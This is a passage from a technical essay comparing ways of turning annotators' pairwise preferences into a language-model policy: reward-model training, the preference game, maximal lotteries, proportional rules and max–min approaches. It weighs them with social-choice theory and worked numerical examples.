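| B | 0% | 48% |
| C | 0% | 5% |

B loses to both A and C, yet an error of two percentage points gives it almost half the output. Reward-model training on the same mistaken figures, with even sampling, would still choose A, because the error only lowers A's Borda score from 0.555 to 0.545, which is still above C's second-place score of 0.5.

The game's mistake has only a small effect on win rates. If every share in the learned matrix is within ε of the truth, the resulting policy wins at least ½ − ε of its comparisons against any opponent. In this example, a model that always gave A would beat the mistaken policy only 51% of the time. A developer who checks win rates could easily miss the error, even though it determines whether the people who like B best ever see B.

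More data reduces random errors, but slowly. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, y2 beats y1 with 50.2% of the votes, and the lead would reach two standard errors only after about 225,000 comparisons of that pair. If the preference model has a systematic bias, such as favouring longer answers, more comparisons with the same bias won't correct it.

A developer can also plan for the worst case. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* does this for uncertainty about the mix of annotators. On LMArena votes, its most cautious lottery reduced the drop in win rate on new votes from about six percentage points to two. The groups that fared best under the standard lottery fared slightly worse under this one. The method accounts only for changes in the mix of groups, so it doesn't protect against a preference model that makes the same error for every group.

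## Arguments for majority rule, compromise and strength of preference

In the five-annotator example, the preference game always produces A, which most annotators rank first, and reward-model training always produces B, which nobody ranks last. Supporters of majority rule would defend A, and supporters of compromise would defend B. Others would want the response that benefits people most on average, which depends on how strongly each person prefers one response to another.

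### The case for majority rule

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider it a defect that reward-model training can overrule a majority. They want a model to return any response that a majority ranks first and, more generally, any Condorcet winner. They appeal mostly to intuition, but the argument seems to need three premises:

1. Every annotator's preference counts equally.
2. If the model could give only A or B, it should give the one that more annotators prefer.
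3. What annotators think of other responses makes no difference to the choice between A and B.

If all three hold, a response that beats every other should win, because replacing it with any of them would displease more people than it would please.

The first two premises have strong support. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single extra vote break a tie. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, starts from May's theorem but rejects the third premise, which is essentially Arrow's independence condition.

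People usually accept the third premise because it prevents spoilers. Maskin adapts an example from the 2016 Republican primaries, in which 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. Trump has the most first places because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich, whom 60% of voters prefer to Trump. But majority rule and Borda's rule both elect Kasich here, so this kind of spoiler is no reason to prefer majority rule to Borda's.

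Maskin counts a candidate as a spoiler only if it takes first-place rankings from another candidate. In the five-annotator example nobody ranks C first, so C isn't a spoiler in this sense, even though adding it changes the Borda winner from A to B. Maskin thinks this change can be justified.

### The case for compromise

Maskin's main example has the same structure as the five annotators, with 55% ranking A, B, C and 45% ranking B, C, A. Borda's rule picks B. If the 45% instead rank B, A, C, the rule picks A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal. Maskin defends it by arguing that people who place C between B and A probably prefer B over A more strongly than people who place C below both.

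To show this, Maskin imagines an outsider who sees a person's ranking but has no information about the responses, so that any three values r > t > s are equally likely to belong to A, B and C in any order. If C lies between B and A, the gap between B and A is r − s. If C lies below both, it is only r − t. Since the same sets of three values are equally likely in both cases, the expected gap is larger when C lies in between.

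If the values of responses A, B and C are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected gap between A and B is 0.5 when C is ranked between them and 0.25 otherwise. With more responses, the expected values from last place to first are still evenly spaced, like Borda's points. Given only the rankings, the Borda winner is therefore the response with the highest expected average value.

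Maskin therefore proposes a weaker version of Arrow's condition. The group's ranking of A and B may depend only on which of the two each person prefers and how many other responses that person places between them. Borda's rule satisfies this condition because those two facts determine the difference between the points a person gives to A and B. Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies the condition together with several milder ones, such as treating all voters alike and never lowering a response because somebody moved it up.

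That proof assumes a continuum of voters, each with negligible influence. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finitely many voters by adding an axiom that small changes in preferences shouldn't have outsized effects. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) also proves a version for finitely many voters. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows that Maskin's weaker condition alone doesn't lead to Borda when there are only three candidates, because other rules also satisfy it.

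Maskin's inference about strength of preference works best before anybody has seen the responses. This limitation matters less because developers choose a training method before they know which responses it will compare. But once the responses exist, a developer may know more about them than their rankings. In the five-annotator example, B and C are adjacent in every ranking, so C could be a clumsier wording of B. If so, C's place between B and A is not evidence of how much B's supporters dislike A. The sensitivity of Borda's rule to near-copies is therefore also an objection to Maskin's argument.

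The older objection that Borda's rule favours bland responses holds for some populations but not for others with the same rankings. The table gives two sets of values that would each produce the five annotators' rankings.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population 1** | | | |
| Three who rank A first | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two who rank B first | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
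| **Population 2** | | | |
| Three who rank A first | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two who rank B first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

In population 1, A's supporters barely like B, and B's supporters would be nearly as happy with A, so choosing B is the mistake critics have in mind. In population 2, B is a good compromise, and choosing A would make three people slightly happier but leave the other two with nothing.

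Some people would accept a lower average utility for a more equal result. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first response scores higher on Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, so blandness can be an advantage by this standard.

### Axioms for maximal lotteries

Majority rule alone gives no answer when majorities form a cycle. The argument for using the game's particular mixture in those cases relies on a 2016 theorem by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig. They derived maximal lotteries from the two conditions introduced earlier, population-consistency (on combining groups of voters) and composition-consistency (on how clones share their probability).

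Brandl and Brandt revised the theorem in 2026. The original version described a population only by the share of voters with each ranking, while the new one covers any finite number of individual voters. It also needs some weaker background conditions:

- Copying every voter the same number of times doesn't change the result.
- A small group can break a tie but can't otherwise overrule an overwhelmingly large one.
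- When a rule allows several lotteries, adding some single voter leaves only one.
- With one voter and two alternatives, the rule doesn't insist on the alternative that the voter likes less.

The theorem needs the last condition, even though it may look obvious. Without it, a rule could reverse every ranking, calculate the maximal lottery for the reversed rankings, and still satisfy the other conditions.

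Neither main axiom is enough by itself to single out the game's mixture. Choosing a random voter's favourite satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Cubing each majority margin before computing the lottery satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. In the earlier cycle of twenty annotators, cubing the margins would change the probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 from 14%, 57% and 29% to about 1%, 88% and 11%. So anyone who thinks the game's mixture gives sensible weights is relying on population-consistency as well as majority rule.

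Brandl and Brandt also prove that no rule can satisfy population-consistency and ignore clones if it only names winners without setting their probabilities. This is an argument for lotteries, but an unattractive result also counts against the axioms that imply it. Maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, and Maskin's theorem includes a similar requirement among its mild conditions. Each rule is the only one that satisfies some appealing list of axioms, and the theorems can't settle which list to accept.

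Maura-Rivero and colleagues make a stronger claim, that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions. This is true only on a restricted domain. The claim relies on a theorem in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, which assumes that each person prefers the lottery more likely to give them the better response. People may rank individual responses in any order, but under this assumption those rankings determine their preferences between lotteries. The theorem also drops Arrow's requirement that the group's preferences be transitive, so the group's preferences can still form a Condorcet cycle.

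The restriction excludes strength of preference. Suppose somebody ranks A over B and B over C, and must choose between B for certain and a lottery with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C. The lottery gives a better response than B 51% of the time, so a person in this domain must prefer it. But no sensible person would prefer the lottery if A and B were both safe answers about a drug dose and C were a lethal one.

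### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms the rest.

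The authors suggest that 80% of users might have high incomes, but they don't put numbers on the benefits. Suppose that mentioning the grant costs each high-income student 1 and benefits each low-income student by 10. The average effect is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2,

so the assistant should mention it. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it. If these are the only two responses, both reward-model training and the preference game give that answer every time. The average favours mentioning the grant whenever the benefit to a low-income student is more than 4.

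This argument requires that benefits to different people can be compared and that a large benefit to a few can outweigh a small loss to many. Maskin doubts that anybody could measure such benefits reliably. Offering somebody a choice between x and y can test whether they prefer x, but no similar test shows how strongly they prefer it. Choices between gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as the strength of their preferences. A rule that counted reported strength would also give people a reason to exaggerate, even with only two options, where majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie.

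Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that favouring people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Pell Grant example is persuasive because an outsider can see why the information matters more to low-income students. Comparison data don't include the reasons for a preference, so a method that gave more weight to strong preferences would also give more weight to fanatics.

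### Why comparisons don't reveal average utility

Suppose mentioning the grant benefited low-income students by only 2. The average effect would be −0.4, so the assistant should leave it out. Yet if students always choose the answer they like better, the comparisons would still split 80% to 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always rank responses by average utility from such comparisons alone, however many it has.

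They also show that reward-model training can get the order wrong even when every majority gets it right. In Population 1 in the table above, for example, majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, which matches the order of the averages, but reward-model training ranks B first.

Real annotators are less consistent, and their inconsistency contains some information about strength. Suppose each annotator values each response y at some u(y) between 0 and 1 and chooses y over z with probability

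σ(η(u(y) − u(z))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each person separately. η measures how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. With η = 10, an annotator who values y 0.1 more than z chooses y 73% of the time. If the difference is 1, the annotator almost always chooses y.

In the Pell Grant example, suppose that on this scale the answer without the grant is worth 0.1 to high-income students and 0 to the others, and the answer with it is worth 0 to high-income students and 1 to the others. With η = 1, the answer that mentions the grant wins 53% of comparisons, because high-income students choose almost at random. With η = 10, it wins only 42%. It wins a majority only when η is below about 5, so in this case less careful annotators would produce a better assistant.

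The same effect can correct both methods. With η = 10, both produce the response with the higher average in each population, A in population 1 and B in population 2.

But Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons can't identify average utility, even for two responses, unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in utility. With η = 10, suppose 32% of annotators value y at 1 more than z and the other 68% value z at 0.1 more than y. Their choices split almost evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent, even though y's average utility is about 0.25 higher.

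Developers could learn more by asking the same person the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that this can recover the ranking by average utility. If the smallest difference between two averages is Δ, the number of repeats needed per person grows only with log(1/Δ). They assume that η is known and that each answer is an independent draw, but somebody who has just compared two responses will probably remember what they chose. Even getting several votes per person is difficult. Chatbot Arena's dataset from January 2024 had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

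### How much average utility each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly a method can do when it learns only from comparisons. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility of the method's policy. The method's distortion is this ratio in the worst possible population, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always does as well as possible. In the Pell Grant example with η = 10, the ratio is 0.20/0.08 = 2.5 for both methods.

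They prove that the preference game has a distortion of exactly

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large, and that no method can guarantee less if each annotator makes one comparison. Without a KL limit, the distortion of reward-model training is at most the square of this number. For large η it is at least about η, twice as high as the game's.

| η | How often an annotator chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the preference game | Upper bound for reward-model training |
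|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for the game is short. As the difference in utility d rises from 0 to 1, the probability of choosing the better response rises from ½ along a curve that gradually flattens. The rise is at most ηLd, where L = ¼ gives the curve's initial slope, and at least ηℓd, where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η gives the slope of a straight line between its two ends. For every annotator, it follows that

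σ(η(u(y) − u(z))) − ½ ≤ η(L·u(y) − ℓ·u(z)).

If y is the better response, this follows from the upper line, and replacing L with the smaller ℓ in front of u(z) only increases the right-hand side. If y is the worse response, it follows from the lower line in the same way.

Draw y from the game's equilibrium policy and z from the policy with the highest average utility, and average over annotators. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the left-hand side is at least zero. This gives 0 ≤ L·U(equilibrium) − ℓ·U(best), where U is average utility. The best policy therefore has at most L/ℓ times the average utility of the equilibrium policy, which is the formula above.

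For reward-model training, the proof has to apply the inequality twice. The Borda winner is only guaranteed to do well against the responses that developers sampled, so the proof compares it with the best response indirectly, through that sample. It then has to show that the sampled responses aren't much better than the winner, which adds a second factor of L/ℓ.

To show that no method can do better than the game, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons all split evenly. With η = 10, for example, 4.8% of annotators could value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 95.2% value that response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The first response is five times as good as any other on average, but single comparisons can't distinguish it, so a method choosing from a long list can only guess. When each annotator makes several comparisons, the same limit applies to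 any method that chooses a response with probability at most 1/m if it loses to all m − 1 others. Both methods here meet that condition.

### What a KL limit changes

The game's guarantee still holds when developers limit how far the policy may move from the reference model. The same limit applies to the opponent, so the equilibrium policy must still hold up against the best allowed policy. Gölz and colleagues show that the guarantee also covers the usual KL penalty, if one compares the trained policy with others no further from the reference model.

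Reward-model training can do far worse under a limit, with a distortion that grows exponentially in η. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three responses, a, b and c, and η = 10. Almost everybody values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and a and c at 0. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Both almost always lose, but b gets the higher score because its few supporters choose it so reliably that it wins slightly more often than a (0.025% against 0.022%).

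Without a limit, this would do no harm, since the trained model would produce c. But if the reference model almost never produces c, a limit can keep c rare, leaving a and b as the main alternatives. The trained model then favors b, whose average utility is 500 times lower than a's.

These numbers hold only if c makes up more than 99.99% of the sampled responses but is almost absent from the reference model's output. Developers often sample comparisons from a model close to the reference, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-model training can be when the comparisons come from the reference model itself. If developers can pair particular responses more often than chance would, the distortion has no upper limit for a given η.

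### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A lower distortion doesn't mean that the game does better in every population, or even in most. In population 2, once η is above about 16, the game produces A, with an average utility of 0.60, while reward-model training without a KL limit produces B, with 0.94. The game's guarantee also weakens as annotators become more reliable, and disappears when they are perfectly consistent.

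Ratios can also exaggerate small losses. In the evenly split population above, the best response is five times as good as the others, but the difference is less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratios also depend on where the scale's zero is set. If both answers in the Pell Grant example were worth an extra 1 to every student, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.11, although the harm to low-income students would be the same.

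In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured losses using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and gave each method one simulated comparison per person. For overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they divided each group's average rating under the best single lottery for that group by its average rating under the policy. In the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 for the preference game but only 1.12 for a policy that served all four coffees equally often.

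In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst group's ratio was 1.36 for the game and 1.74 for choosing evenly, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. The simulated comparisons in both tests were perfectly consistent, so the theory guaranteed nothing, but the losses were still modest. The main tests didn't include reward-model training, so they can't show which of the two methods loses less in practice. The coffee result shows that a policy with the best possible guarantee for the whole population can serve some groups worse than an untrained policy.

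Brodkey and colleagues reduced the worst group's ratio to 1.08 and 1.07 by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. This would also resolve the Pell Grant example, because an assistant that knew students' family incomes could mention the grant only to those who need it.

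## Rules that guarantee minority-preferred responses a share

Under both training methods, a response can be the favourite of 40% of annotators and still have zero probability. The simplest rule that prevents this is random dictatorship, which draws one annotator at random and returns that person's top choice. Each response's probability then equals the share of annotators who rank it first. In the five-annotator example, where three rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the model would produce A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C never.

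Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, because a person's ranking matters only if the draw selects them, and then they do best by naming their true favourite. But the rule ignores everything below first place. In the earlier example where 49.5% rank X, Z, Y, another 49.5% rank Y, Z, X and 1% rank Z, X, Y, it would choose the compromise Z only 1% of the time, and everyone would get their last choice about half the time.

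Giving minority-preferred responses a share of the probability also satisfies fewer users overall. If annotators split 60/40 between two answers and users have the same preferences, a model that always gives the majority's answer satisfies 60% of users, but the minority never gets its answer. Random dictatorship gives the majority's answer 60% of the time and the minority's 40% of the time, so it satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users on average.

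### Two populations with the same preference matrix

Pairwise shares don't determine first choices, as an earlier example showed, so developers who have only those shares can't use random dictatorship. Kim and colleagues give another example, with two populations:

- In population 1, a third of annotators rank y1, y2, y3, a third rank y2, y1, y3, and a third rank y3, y1, y2.
- In population 2, two thirds rank y1, y2, y3 and one third rank y3, y2, y1.

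In both populations, two thirds of annotators prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y1 to y3, and two thirds prefer y2 to y3. Random dictatorship would produce y2 a third of the time for population 1 and never for population 2, but a method that uses only the pairwise preference matrix must return the same policy for both. Voting theorists call such methods C2 rules, and Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods in their survey are C2 rules.

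More comparisons wouldn't help, because the matrix in the example is already exact. Developers would instead have to ask annotators to pick their favourite from a list of several responses. For open-ended text, even that would only show their favourite among those listed.

### Sharing probability by worst results

Kim and colleagues use the matrix to limit how many people could rank each response first. Let u(y) be the response's worst pairwise result, the smallest value of P(y ≻ z) over all its rivals z. Everyone who ranks y first also prefers it to each rival, so the share who rank it first can't be larger than u(y). The policy then makes each probability proportional to this limit:

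π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z).

Since y's first-choice share is at most u(y), y's probability is at least that share divided by Σ u(z). Kim and colleagues call a rule population-proportional if every response's probability is always at least some positive fraction α of its first-choice share. Their rule guarantees α = 1/Σ u(z), which a developer can calculate from the matrix without knowing anyone's first choice.

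In the five-annotator example, A's worst result is 0.6, B's is 0.4 (against A) and C's is 0 (against B). These add up to 1, so the policy produces A 60% of the time, B 40% and C 0%, the same as random dictatorship. The table applies the rule to several other populations, including the earlier example in which nine of fifteen annotators want secular advice about mourning and six want religious advice.

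| Population | Share who rank each response first | Policy | Guaranteed fraction of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five annotators | A 60%, B 40%, C 0% | A 60%, B 40%, C 0% | 1 |
| Population 1 | y1, y2 and y3 33% each | y1 50%, y2 25%, y3 25% | 0.75 |
| Population 2 | y1 67%, y2 0%, y3 33% | y1 50%, y2 25%, y3 25% | 0.75 |
| Compromise | X 40%, Y 35%, Z 25% | X 30%, Y 26%, Z 44% | 0.74 |
| Mourning | r 40%, s1, s2 and s3 20% each | r 29%, s1, s2 and s3 24% each | 0.71 |

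The religious answer r, which the preference game never produces, now appears 29% of the time. For populations 1 and 2, no other policy could guarantee every first choice more than 0.75 of its support. To guarantee a fraction α in both populations, a policy would need to give y1 a probability of at least 2α/3 and each of the others at least α/3. These add up to 4α/3, which can't be more than 1, so α can't be more than 0.75.

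The guarantee weakens as the list of responses grows. When annotators split evenly on every pair among M responses, any policy gives at least one response a probability of at most 1/M. Half the annotators might rank that response first and the other half last, so its probability may be only 2/M times the share who rank it first, or 2% of that share when there are a hundred responses. Kim and colleagues conclude that no method based on pairwise shares can always guarantee more than 2/M. Their own rule achieves this bound because the worst pairwise results of any two responses add up to at most 1, which keeps Σ u(z) at or below M/2.

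The definition also sets no upper limit on a response's probability. In another of the paper's examples, 60% of annotators rank y3 first, 30% rank y1 first and 10% rank y2 first. The worst results are 0.6 for y3, 0.3 for y1 and 0.4 for y2, so the policy gives y2 31% and y1 23%, even though more annotators rank y1 first and 60% prefer it to y2.

Duplicate responses cause a similar problem. Suppose 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the developer adds a second wording of B that annotators like exactly as much as the first. Each wording's worst result is 0.4, so together they get 57% of the probability and A gets 43%. Random dictatorship would still give A 60%.

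Long lists of bad answers may be a bigger problem for language models. The rule gives a response nothing if everyone prefers some other response to it, but a few mistaken labels are enough to give it a share. Suppose a good answer competes with 1,000 bad ones, each of which wins 1% of its comparisons with the good one and ties with the other bad ones. The bad answers' lowest win rates add up to 10, compared with 0.99 for the good answer, so the good answer gets only 9% of the probability. A KL penalty would help if the reference model rarely produced the bad answers, and Kim and colleagues use one when they train a language model.

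### Less to gain from misreporting

The rule satisfies monotonicity, unlike the preference game. Moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers that response's worst result or raises another response's worst result.

The worst-result rule also limits what a group can gain by lying. Kim and colleagues prove that annotators who make up a share w of the population can't raise their favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. The game has no such limit. In their example, three groups of about a third each have different favourites, and each group has no overall preference between the other two responses. Suppose the groups that favour y1, y2 and y3 make up 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3%. Response y1 narrowly beats both others, so the game always produces it. If everyone who favours y3 pretends to prefer y2 to y1, the majorities form a cycle, and the game produces y3 94% of the time.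 Under the worst-result rule, the same lie raises y3's probability only from 33% to 37%.

### Proportional shares or the Condorcet winner

A rule is Condorcet consistent if it gives all the probability to the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. No rule can be both Condorcet consistent and population-proportional, even with only two responses. If 60% of annotators prefer y1 and 40% prefer y2, then y1 is the Condorcet winner and must get all the probability. But y2 has 40% of the first choices, so a population-proportional rule must give it some. The proof applies whatever data the rule uses, so complete rankings wouldn't remove the conflict.

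A developer can still choose a position between the two. Kim and colleagues add a parameter β ≥ 0:

π(y) ∝ u(y) · exp(β u(y)).

With β = 0, this is the original rule. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the response whose worst pairwise result is best, which is the winner under the minimax voting rule. A Condorcet winner is always that response, because its worst result is above one half, while every rival loses to it and so has a worst result below one half. When there is no Condorcet winner, a large β usually still produces a single response, whereas the game would mix several.

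In the five-annotator example, β = 10 raises A from 60% to 92%. When two responses split 51/49, the same β raises the majority's response only to 56%. A narrow majority therefore changes the output much less than a clear one, and the output doesn't jump at one half as it does under both standard methods.

### Tests on films and a language model

In the earlier MovieLens test, reward-model training had a win rate of 0.778 and the game had a win rate of 0.771. Both had a proportionality of zero, where proportionality is the lowest ratio of a film's probability to its first-choice support.

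With β = 0, the worst-result rule had a proportionality of 0.487, so every film's share of recommendations was at least 48.7% of its share of first choices. Its win rate was only 0.599, not far above the 0.5 expected from random recommendations. As Kim and colleagues increased β, the win rate rose to 0.778 and proportionality fell to zero. Protecting every first choice therefore meant a much lower win rate in this test, although win rate counts a recommendation as a failure even when it is exactly what a minority wants.

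The researchers also measured how much probability a group could add to its favourite by misreporting. The average gain was 0.061 for reward-model training, 0.012 for the game and 0.0009 for the worst-result rule with β = 1.

They also applied the rule to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in the colour, expertise and style tests they used for DPO. The expertise and style tests each had two simulated groups, 80% and 20% of the population, that wanted different kinds of answer.

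| Test | Method | Win rate against the original model | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Worst-result rule, β = 0 | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Colours | Worst-result rule, β = 1 | 0.843 | 0.0003 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.857 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Worst-result rule, β = 0 | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| Expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Style | Worst-result rule, β = 0 | 0.840 | 0.501 |
| Style | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |

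The colours show the expected trade-off, but the results for the two groups are less convincing. With only two kinds of answer, the rule should be exactly proportional and score 1. It scored 0.143 for expertise, hardly better than DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise in GPT-4.1's classification of the answers, and the KL penalty probably contributed too. They left the preference game out of these tests because it can't learn from a fixed set of comparisons. They describe the results as initial evidence that the method scales.

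### Changing the game's payoff

Another idea is to keep the game but replace its payoff, P(y ≻ z), with some function Ψ of it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* works out which functions preserve the game's majority properties when there are no ties. The game is Condorcet consistent if and only if

- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) whenever t is above ½, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) whenever t is below ½.

The function doesn't have to increase steadily. A learned preference model can therefore be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the right winner, as long as it correctly identifies which response each majority prefers and treats identical responses as tied.

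To keep the policy within the top cycle, which the paper calls Smith consistency, Ψ must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) if it is continuous at ½. This condition makes the game equivalent to a symmetric one, where neither player has an advantage. According to the paper, several preference models in use don't guarantee this symmetry, because their estimates of P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) need not add up to 1.

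Under all these payoffs, the response preferred by a 51% majority gets all the probability, so a developer who wants proportional shares needs a payoff that violates the Condorcet condition. The paper's target is the matching policy described earlier, π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), where r is the Bradley–Terry score. If annotators' rankings follow the Luce model, π(y) is also the share of annotators who rank y first. The preference share for a pair then depends only on the ratio of the two target probabilities, so a payoff calculated from that share must have the form f(π(y)/π(z)), with a constant payoff C when the two responses are identical.

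For the target to be the only equilibrium policy, it has to earn the same payoff against every response the opponent could give. The paper proves that a smooth f must then have the form f(x) = a/x + b. With n possible responses, the target's payoff against response z is

b + (C + (n − 1)a − b) · π(z).

This is the same for every z only if b = C + (n − 1)a. The payoff would therefore have to change with the number of possible responses, which nobody knows for open-ended text. The only alternative is a = 0, which makes every payoff the same and every policy an equilibrium.

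A payoff that depends on the number of responses, n, does work. Suppose that preferences split 60/40 between responses A and B, and that a player earns 1 for giving the same response as the opponent, loses 2/3 for giving A when the opponent gives B, and loses 3/2 for giving B when the opponent gives A. The best policy then gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. With three responses, the reward for matching would have to be 2.

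The theorem doesn't cover payoffs that are continuous but not smooth, or games with a penalty term, and the paper leaves both cases open. A penalty might well succeed, since reward-model training can match the reward model's shares if an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty.

### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward models, or ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and z, the total weight of the models that score y above z equals the share of annotators who prefer y to z. For the five annotators, two reward models are enough. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them B, C, A. The developer trains a separate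 policy on each reward model. Choosing between the policies at random, with probabilities equal to the reward models' weights, gives A 60% of the time and B 40%.

The number of rewards need not grow with the number of annotators. If each of k rewards reproduces the preferences of a randomly drawn annotator, the expected squared error in any pairwise share is at most 1/(4k), so 25 rewards keep the typical error to about ten percentage points. However, nobody observes annotators' complete preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble from pairwise shares is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Halpern and colleagues therefore add rewards one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones.

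They tested this on four datasets with several judgements per pair, though one of the datasets used simulated annotators. Ensembles of two to four rewards usually predicted the split among annotators better than any single reward could if it had to give its whole vote to the response it preferred. This is a weak baseline, because a single reward can predict a 60/40 split in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The rewards ranked new responses differently, but the researchers didn't train a policy on each one, so the test doesn't show how often minority-preferred responses would appear.

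Calibration alone doesn't guarantee such responses a share either. A reward that ranks y1, y2, y3, with a weight of two thirds, and one that ranks y3, y2, y1, with a weight of one third, are together perfectly calibrated for both populations 1 and 2 above. If the annotators come from population 1, the resulting policies never produce y2, even though a third of the annotators rank it first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't distinguish such populations, and suggest asking annotators to rank several responses or choose the best of them. Their method doesn't require annotators' identities, but it does require the split of opinion on each pair, which developers discard when they keep only the majority's label.

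### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward to each group of annotators and train one policy to maximize the average reward, minus the KL penalty, of the group for which it is lowest. They prove that a single reward must serve a group with distinctive preferences badly by at least some amount, which grows as the group's share of the annotators falls. In their film-review example, most annotators wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. Training on a single reward produced very positive text without regard to length.

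This max–min approach protects groups regardless of their size. Suppose two groups each value their own favourite response at 1 and the other group's at 0. Without a penalty, the policy gives each favourite half the time, whether the groups split 60/40 or 99/1. A very small group can therefore get far more than its proportional share.

The result also depends on how the developer compares rewards between groups. Annotators' comparisons reveal only differences between a group's scores, so adding 1 to all of the second group's scores would fit the data equally well. The first group would then always be worse off, and the policy would produce only the first group's favourite. Developers have to choose a zero point for each group, and they can't determine from annotators' comparisons which choice is fair.

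Max–min requires enough data from every group, and either each annotator's group label or enough comparisons per annotator to infer it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority had to be about 20% of the population before max–min brought its results close to the majority's. With less data, the learned reward is least accurate for the group max–min is supposed to protect. The paper's alternative learns text features from all annotators together and uses each group's own data only to weight them, which improved win rates by up to 20%.

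### A different answer for each user

These methods still choose one policy for everybody. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a model should learn what each user wants. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a personalized model can give each user the kind they like, whereas random dictatorship would satisfy only 52%. The paper adds that the losses from a single policy accumulate across qualities. For example, if 40% of users are in the minority on each of formality, detail and style, and these preferences are independent, only 22% are in the majority on all three.

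Personalisation needs information about the person using the model, such as a stated preference or a history of choices. A new user has no history, so the developer still needs a rule for the default answer. Prompting a model to adopt a viewpoint requires less data, but Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that the answers are often inconsistent or stereotyped. They also worry that extreme personalisation would reinforce people's biases, and they suggest letting users choose from a small ensemble of policies as a compromise.

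### Responses that should get no share

A rule that guarantees a share to every response that some annotators rank first also guarantees a share to harmful responses. If 5% of annotators rank an answer with a dangerous drug dose first, random dictatorship gives that answer to one user in twenty. The worst-result rule also has to give it some probability, and nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it from a harmless answer that 5% of annotators rank first.

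If 60% of annotators prefer a false answer to the true one, both standard methods always give the false answer, while a proportional rule would sometimes give the true one. But when most annotators can recognise the correct answer, a proportional rule produces errors that majority rule would avoid.

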